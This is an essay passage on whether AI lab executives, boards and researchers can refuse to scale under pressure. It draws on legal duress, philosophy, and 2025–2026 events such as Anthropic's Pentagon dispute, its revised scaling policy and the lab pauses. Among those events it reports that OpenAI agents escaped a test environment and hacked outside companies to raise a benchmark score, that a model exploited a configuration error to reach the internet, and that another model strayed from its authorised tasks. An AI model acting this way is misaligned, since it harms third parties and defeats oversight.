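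US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

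On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and told him that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of government systems, and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the department's many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

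Amodei refused publicly on the 26th, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (quoted in Venable, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military and supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. In March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

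Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She noted that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger, and told it "we are very close here". Her ruling struck down one designation and the wider ban.

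Anthropic challenged the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in April to suspend it during the case. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in the military's use of AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to worry that lives might be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority also held that the law did not require Anthropic to have intended any harm, which the dissenting judge disputed.

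The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The majority in Washington attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiations and saw "no causal connection" between it and Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If the majority is right, Anthropic suffered for refusing, whereas if Judge Lin is right, it suffered mainly for speaking publicly about its views. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely, but the court had not yet decided.

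The cost to Anthropic is hard to estimate. It told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and it has since claimed billions in lost business, but no court has confirmed a figure. Mint reports that government contracts brought in less than 1 per cent of its revenue, so the main danger was that contractors and other customers might stop buying from it. Judge Lin wrote in a heading of the order that the government's actions "threaten to cripple" the company. Investors nevertheless bought $81.3 billion of its shares less than nine months after the refusal.

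Amodei could not have pleaded duress if he had given in. Hegseth threatened no physical force, and the courts disagree about whether the sanctions were lawful. But Amodei had three days to answer an explicit demand from one of the most powerful officials in the world, and he refused it and the company survived. This is evidence against the claim that no head of a leading lab could be firm enough to resist a threat to the business.

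This is only one case, and Anthropic had some advantages. It was refusing to sell a product for two uses, which is a much smaller sacrifice than refusing to train new models. It could go to court, which a lab can't do when a rival releases something better. It also had public support, including a brief to the appeals court from employees of OpenAI and Google, and a reputation for principle may have attracted some customers. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* says that OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands. If reasonable firmness meant average conduct, that would be some evidence that a reasonably firm company would have given in too. However, their leaders may have seen nothing wrong with the terms, in which case they didn't need to be firm.

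### The fear that a worse actor will win

Lab leaders often say that losing money or position worries them less than the prospect of a reckless company or a hostile government building the most powerful systems first. This is a fear for the public, and it may be sincere and well founded. It can weigh on a person more heavily than any threat to his shares.

A lab leader who says that he must keep ahead of a worse rival is offering a justification rather than an excuse, because he claims to be doing right. His case resembles Toscano's in that Toscano was afraid for his wife as well as himself, but Toscano never claimed that it was right to write the false medical report. If the lab leader is wrong about the consequences, we can ask how carefully he reached his view, but not whether he lacked firmness, because a much braver person with the same beliefs would also have trained the model.

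Hegseth used a similar argument when he told Anthropic that other vendors would do what it would not. Amodei refused, although he could expect the department to find a more compliant supplier. A critic might ask why he accepts the same reasoning as grounds to keep building new models. He could reply that agreeing to the Pentagon's terms would have given him no control over how the department used Claude, whereas staying at the front of the industry lets him influence how safely other labs work. That may be true, but he would need evidence of how much influence he has.

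Many leaders probably fear for both the public and themselves, and may not know which fear moves them more. One test is whether a leader would be relieved if an equally careful rival took a commanding lead. If so, his fear is for the public. If he would still race to catch up, he is protecting his own position, which courts have long expected people of ordinary courage to risk.

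## How executives and boards can refuse to scale

An executive who is willing to risk his company's position can refuse to scale in several ways, most of them much milder than closing the company. He could hold a finished model back for a month, or stop one training run and let the others continue. When a lab leader says he has no choice, it matters which of these steps he thinks he can't take, because pressure that makes it very hard to stop permanently may not make a short delay very hard.

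### Five ways to refuse

| Form of refusal | What the lab gives up | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Income from the new model for a few weeks or months | The chief executive, usually with a senior safety officer |
| Limiting access | Customers who can't use the model, or can use only part of it | The chief executive, usually with a senior safety officer |
| Pausing a training run | Time, and perhaps a lead over rivals | The chief executive, or a board that overrules him |
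| Pledging to stop if others do | Nothing until the others stop | The chief executive and the board |
| Stopping alone | A place among the leading labs, and possibly the company | The chief executive and the board, if staff and investors let them |

The cost rises roughly from top to bottom, though delaying a release by a year would cost more than pausing training for two weeks. A delay counts as refusing to scale only if the lab is waiting for stated safety conditions, and not for something like an unfinished data centre.

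Stopping is not physically difficult, but someone has to order it. OpenAI has built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of such an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

At Anthropic, the power to refuse to scale lies mainly with the chief executive. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, he and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any training or release that follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. At OpenAI, a model needs a safety review before employees can use it in their work, and another before the public can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions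 and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

A researcher can seldom stop a training run, but a safety tester can decline to pass a model, and Anthropic's policy allows staff to report breaches anonymously. Directors can withhold approval when executives ask for it, or take the drastic step of replacing the chief executive to stop a training run. So the chief executive has more ways to refuse than anyone else in the company, which makes his claim to have had no choice the least convincing.

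### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once pledged to pause even if other labs did not. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

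Anthropic argues in the new policy that the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful lab paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not promise to follow the industry-wide advice on its own.

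Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons in a post published the same day. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had been slow to act and had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which described security against the most capable states' spies as "currently not possible".

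The last reason is weaker than it looks, because the old pledge was meant for exactly this situation, in which a lab could build a model but not the safeguards for it. If the lab can't build the safeguards, it would have to pause for a long time, which may be very expensive but is still possible.

Anthropic's main argument is a justification, because it claims that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous. If that is right, nobody needed to be firm. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation of pausing alone among careless rivals "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because of pressure it expected, before finding out whether it could withstand that pressure. This is a little like Toscano announcing in 1969 that he would sign a false medical report if a gang ever asked him to. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since a false report would have been wrong even if others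 were writing them too, whereas Anthropic thinks its rivals' conduct changes what it ought to do.

A company that expects to break a promise has some reason to withdraw it early. The people who predicted their own behaviour in the Dutch experiment were far too confident, and such a company may know itself better than they did. Withdrawing the promise also avoids misleading people who would otherwise rely on it.

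Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one of Anthropic's board members wrote that the new system avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows he won't be able to resist the Sirens' song. The rope lets an ordinary man do what would otherwise take extraordinary firmness. A fixed pledge can do the same for a chief executive, who can tell an impatient investor that the company's own rules forbid him to go on. But the board member had a point, because a fixed pledge is dangerous if the company can't tell when it should stop applying, and Anthropic had found that its thresholds were much vaguer than it expected.

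The new policy still contains some promises to delay "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments for safety, it will delay until it can match them. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind. Lab leaders describe that situation when they say they can't stop, and a pledge covering it would require firmness, because the pressure is much greater than on a lab that is far ahead or has only careful rivals.

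The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider labs' safety commitments worthless. Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a "living document" and changed it openly before the old rule applied. That is a fair answer to a charge of deceit, but it gives little assurance that the next promise will hold, since a company that can rewrite its promises whenever they become burdensome is only weakly bound by them. Anthropic had published three further revisions by the end of May 2026.

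### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses followed security failures, the best known of which happened in July. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

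OpenAI paused some of its training in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. OpenAI resumed the training after about two weeks under tighter controls (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, at first only to a limited set of users.

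On 20 September another OpenAI model, still in training, exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. During the halt, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks.

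| Lab | What it held back | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Mythos model | February to June 2026 | About four months |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | August 2026 | About two weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From October 2026 | Open-ended |
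| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 | At least six weeks |

Anthropic, which had less severe incidents, also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations that summer and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns.

People who have not yet tried to refuse something can easily overestimate how hard refusing would be. When OpenAI resumed training in October, it cut its most capable models off from the live internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier doubted that a company acting alone would find this worth the trouble. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he thought it would practically mean moving research teams into the data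 centres. OpenAI instead gave the models a large library of saved web pages and simulated websites. This may have meant a real loss in training quality, but the burden was evidently bearable.

In the latest delay, Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would put off training its next model until at least January to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and the security of its weights (the files that contain a trained model). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he denied any link to a security incident and said the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied by January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of dozens who had already moved.

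techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough. The post does accept that the company moved something, because the prospectus for its share sale, filed in October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Meanwhile Anthropic's products came out on time, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

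### From pausing to stopping

It is hard to claim that a leading lab cannot pause, because two of them did so more than once while competing with each other. A chief executive who says that nobody in his position could delay a training run by a month has to explain why his position is worse than theirs was.

A lab that paused briefly could not necessarily have stopped. Amodei described six weeks as a substantial delay because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same reasoning, a lab may keep its place after a six-week pause but will probably lose it after a year. It would also have to keep paying for computing power. During a short pause it can use the machines to serve customers or test safeguards, but a long one could leave it with bills like Anthropic's and no competitive models to sell.

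The delays are also small compared with how fast the labs now improve their models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress at the company stopped for six weeks, which it did not, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as at the old pace.

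It is unclear how much firmness OpenAI's pauses required. After its agents broke into other companies, OpenAI faced anxious customers, politicians and journalists, many of whom would have been angrier if it had carried on as before. An executive in that position might pause because he is giving in to pressure. The test of firmness is whether he refuses when most of the people he depends on want him to go ahead. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, since by Amodei's account no incident forced it. But Amodei had already called publicly for the industry to slow down, and would have looked foolish if his own company had not.

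The cost of the pauses is also unknown. OpenAI said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), but gave no figure that an outsider could check. Revenue reports do not help much, because a lab's current income comes from models it trained earlier. A pause in training would reduce income later, and even then nobody could say what the lab would have earned without the pause.

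Share prices should react faster, because investors try to anticipate future losses. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this does not prove that investors like delays. The techtrenches post points out that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to them that day, so some funds had to buy the shares. It also notes that the prospectus had disclosed the delay a month before. Still, people who bought shares in November could have read about the delay first, and they bought anyway. The fear that investors would desert a cautious lab looks exaggerated, at least for a pause of this length.

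None of this shows whether a lab could stop for a year or two while its rivals continued, because no leading lab has tried. A chief executive who says that stopping would ruin the company may be right, but he could give evidence for the claim. He knows how much cash the company has, which contracts it could cancel, and how long customers usually stay with an older model. He could use these to estimate how many months the company would survive without a new model, and publish the estimate. The claim that the company is unable to stop would be much weaker if the estimate were eighteen months than if it were three.

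Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. In the same sentence, which WPXI quotes, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He presumably meant that the whole world could not stop, which doesn't rule out one company stopping. But his promise depends on what he believes, and a man whose fortune and life's work depend on building AI safely will find it very hard to conclude that it can't be done.

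### Slowing down together

Several lab leaders say they would go slower if their rivals did too. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a worldwide mechanism to coordinate a pause, the first leading lab to do so, according to Axios. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the labs had to improve their models more slowly. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also thought that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

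Amodei proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and promised to do this at Anthropic whatever the others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing progress in this way "does not mean halting model training".

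The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects the replies. Altman agreed that the labs needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Hassabis also supported a slowdown, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI runs a competing lab, wrote "Dario is right". Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down. Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A few days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

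If the leaders of AI labs mean it when they say they would prefer to go slowly as long as everyone else did, they are in what economists call an assurance game, where each needs only to be confident that the others will slow down too. Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so even a firm promise from a rival gives him no selfish reason to slow down. In an assurance game, a leader can't make the others stop, but he can make it safer for them to stop by slowing a little first and letting them check that he has. Outside evaluators and short pauses are useful for this reason.

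It also gives critics a way to test a leader's sincerity, since a leader who says he would slow down if he could trust his rivals should be keen to let them verify what he is doing. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This is more than most companies allow, and OpenAI may extend the arrangement later. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators while arguing that the arrangement falls well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

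Calling for regulation also counts in a leader's favour, since it is his equivalent of going to the police, which Toscano never did. Amodei has repeatedly asked Congress and the public for regulation, and in November he proposed letting regulators block the training of dangerous models. A leader has a better excuse for not relying on the government if it refuses to help, but a worse one if his company is working against the help he says he wants. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders warned of AI's dangers.

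In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to the industry policing itself, especially under the guidance of the man whose company is winning. A general slowdown would suit whoever is ahead. That is a good reason for somebody other than Amodei to set the pace, but it doesn't show that he should go faster in the meantime. Amodei also can't easily say that his own decisions make no difference, since he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...".

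### The OpenAI board in November 2023

A chief executive who wants to refuse to scale needs the board's support, and if the chief executive does not want to refuse, the board may have to. OpenAI's board came closest to testing this when it dismissed Altman in 2023. The board did not give safety as its reason, but the episode showed the opposition a board can face when it defies the people who run and finance a lab.

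At the time, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote on it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a seat. OpenAI said in its charter that its primary duty was to humanity, and promised to stop competing with a careful rival and help it if that rival came close to building human-level AI first. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

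The board had the legal power to do all this, but it had told almost nobody in advance and explained very little afterwards. Over the weekend investors pressed it to bring Altman back. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever signed the letter too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

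Nobody threatened the directors with violence, and employees are free to leave a job. The outside directors had little of their own to lose, but they could lose the company they were responsible for, which makes their firmness hard to judge. If nearly everyone had gone to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same systems under a board with no special duty to humanity. A director could reasonably conclude that holding out would defeat its own purpose. That is a justification for giving in, and even a very brave director might have accepted it. Toner reportedly took a sterner view, telling executives during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

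In return for giving way, the directors also kept Altman and Brockman off the board initially and got the company to agree to an independent investigation. They still failed to hold to the one decision they had made, partly because of how they made it. Employees had no evidence that Altman had done anything seriously wrong, so they had no reason to give up their shares and their chief executive for the board's sake. A board that dismissed a chief executive for training a model that had failed its published safety tests would have a much better chance of keeping some of its staff.

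### Whether a board can be firm

A board can be called firm or weak, because some boards keep to a decision under pressure and others don't. The difference depends on more than how brave each director is.

A board's vote can look weak even when no director has been weak. Suppose three directors agree that they should refuse to release a new model only if it is seriously dangerous and refusing would make the world safer. Anna thinks both conditions are met. Ben thinks the model is dangerous but that refusing wouldn't help, because a rival will release a similar one anyway. Carla thinks refusing would help if the model were dangerous, but doubts that it is. A majority accepts each condition, yet the board votes two to one to release the model. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An outsider who knew only that most of the directors thought the model was dangerous might accuse the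 board of cowardice, although each director voted according to his or her beliefs.

More often, firmness depends on the directors' effect on each other. One director who says no may embolden the rest, as the defiant "teachers" did in Milgram's experiments, and one who publicly changes sides, as Sutskever did, can weaken their resolve. Unlike an individual, a group can keep refusing after one member gives in, provided that the people pressuring it can't choose the replacement.

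Independence, legal duties and a written mission ought to help a board refuse, but OpenAI's board had all three in 2023 and still reversed its firing of Sam Altman within five days. Its outside directors held no shares, its legal duty was to humanity, and its charter put the mission before profit. These protections gave the directors the right to refuse and less temptation to give in, but no control over the staff or Microsoft's computers, without which little of the company would have been left. A board that expects to refuse one day can avoid some of these problems by choosing an interim chief executive who agrees with it, telling employees beforehand which test results would make it stop, and not depending on a single supplier that could hire everyone away.

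Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation with directors appointed by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, those directors must put the mission before shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. These terms are stronger than a general duty to humanity because they specify the decision and who may make it. They also give the directors a reason to fear going ahead. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. No court has yet ruled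 on his claims, but a director can now tell an impatient investor that the state may punish the company for moving too fast.

Anthropic relies more on its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It said when it announced the trust in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. That protects the board from shareholders better than an ordinary election would, though the original terms let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trustees have less power over the company's safety rules, because the board only has to consult them before it changes the Responsible Scaling Policy.

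The policy gives the trustees one power that bears directly on the plea of competition. If the argument that other labs' models are just as dangerous plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a risky model, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve the risk report by themselves. The board and the trust must both explicitly agree. The rule is sensible because people under competitive pressure are poor judges of how much that pressure should count. But someone has to decide whether the argument played a major role, and version 3.0 of the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a company employee.

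## Resigning

Under the duress test, courts consider what chances the defendant had to escape. For most people at an AI lab, the obvious escape is to resign. A researcher can seldom stop a training run and a director may be outvoted, but either can leave.

Resigning ends a person's part in the work. It may also slow the work down, if the lab can't easily replace them, and it may send a signal to colleagues, the public or a government. Each of these can happen without the others. A junior researcher who leaves a large team and gives family reasons has ended her part, but she probably hasn't delayed the next model, and nobody has learned that she thought it dangerous. A famous researcher who denounces one lab and joins another sends a strong signal but goes on doing similar work. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, lists several people who moved between labs or founded new ones, and thinks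 the news neglects those who leave the industry for good. A resignation can even speed the work up. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully, and gave the industry another competitor.

The duress test requires only that a person end their own part in the wrongdoing. Toscano only had to refuse to write the report. He didn't have to break up Leonardo's ring, and another doctor might well have written the report the next day. Likewise, a researcher who resigns has stopped doing what she thinks is wrong, even if the lab trains the model on schedule.

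A chief executive bears more responsibility because he can refuse to scale. If he resigns instead of cancelling a dangerous training run, he leaves the decision to someone who may be keen to go ahead. A director who resigns also gives up a vote. For both, resignation makes most sense after they have tried to refuse and been overruled.

### George the chemist

In a well-known case from *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, who must decide whether to take part in work he thinks is wrong. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to work, which strains the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory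 will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would push the research along faster. The older man admits that he wants George partly because of this rival's zeal.

Utilitarians judge an act by its overall consequences, so they should tell George to take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams doubted that this answer was right, let alone obviously right. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions he lives by. If he must drop it whenever someone else's plans make dropping it more beneficial, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's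 deepest commitments and his actions.

George could be accused of keeping his hands clean while other people bear the consequences. Williams discussed this charge in a later essay on moral self-indulgence. A man deserves the criticism if he refuses because he likes to think of himself as someone with clean hands, but not if he refuses because he cares about the people the weapons would kill.

Williams did not think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In a companion case, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but will let nineteen go if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, though not merely because nineteen is more than one. A lab researcher who believes she is lowering the risk of human extinction could say she is more like Jim than George. But Jim would see the nineteen villagers go free, whereas the researcher has to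 take the benefits of staying largely on trust, often from the people who want to keep her.

If George took the job while still believing it was wrong, he could ask us to excuse him because of his family's hardship, and many people would. Few researchers at AI labs could cite similar hardship.

### Joseph Rotblat

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice when he was already working on the atomic bomb, as he described in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). He was a Pole working in Liverpool when the Second World War began. He started research on a bomb because he feared that Germany would build one, and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. He later decided that this reasoning was wrong, because such a threat might not have deterred Hitler. In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb programme, at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

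In March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at a private dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because the Soviets were America's allies. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their own bomb project. He no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave.

Security officers then accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that parts of their file on him were invented, and the head of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

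Rotblat's departure ended his own part in the project but had no other effect at the time. The project tested a bomb seven months later, and his colleagues couldn't see his leaving as a protest because he had given them a different reason. His departure became a signal to others only decades later. He spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

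Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he asked them why they stayed. They most often cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether the bomb would work and thought they could debate its use after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan and put the question off until the war ended. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists there were content to let others decide how their work was used.

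This is one man's account of other people's motives, and the second group may have been right by their own standards. But only those who feared for their careers offered anything like pressure as an excuse. Those who were curious and those who put the question off needed a deadline for deciding more than they needed extra courage.

### Researchers who left the labs

Several people who had worked on making OpenAI's systems safe left the company in 2024. Jan Leike co-led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May and wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He has not said what he lost by leaving,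 but he joined Anthropic within two weeks to do similar research, so his career hardly suffered. OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team and spread its work among other groups, which presumably was not what he wanted.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, risked much more. He had joined in 2022 hoping that the company would grow more careful as its systems became more powerful. He left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle human-level AI responsibly. Under OpenAI's exit terms, departing employees could lose their vested shares (those already earned) if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. His shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

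Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end. Journalists reported the exit terms that May, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. But he did not know this when he refused, so anyone judging his firmness should count what he was ready to lose. His departure did not visibly slow OpenAI, but it helped expose the exit terms. He went on to found a small non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop.

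Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. His work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In February 2026 he published a resignation letter warning of a "world in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry and, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, to become "invisible" for a while. Landymore complains in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that the letter gave almost no specifics. Fifteen days later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the letter was too vague to show whether he had objected to that.

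Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week as Sharma and was much clearer about her reasons. She objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and wrote in the *New York Times* that she had once believed she could help the people building AI anticipate the problems it would create. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes her conclusion that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

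Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind for more than two years, tried to persuade the company to change course before he resigned. Google had signed an agreement with the Pentagon that, in his view, lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV, he got more than 250 colleagues to support a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. He announced in July 2026 that he was leaving. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but Turner objects that nothing binds the company to that position.

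### Jacob Coxon

The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, attracted more attention than any of these departures. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation in a thread on X, where he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces part of the thread.

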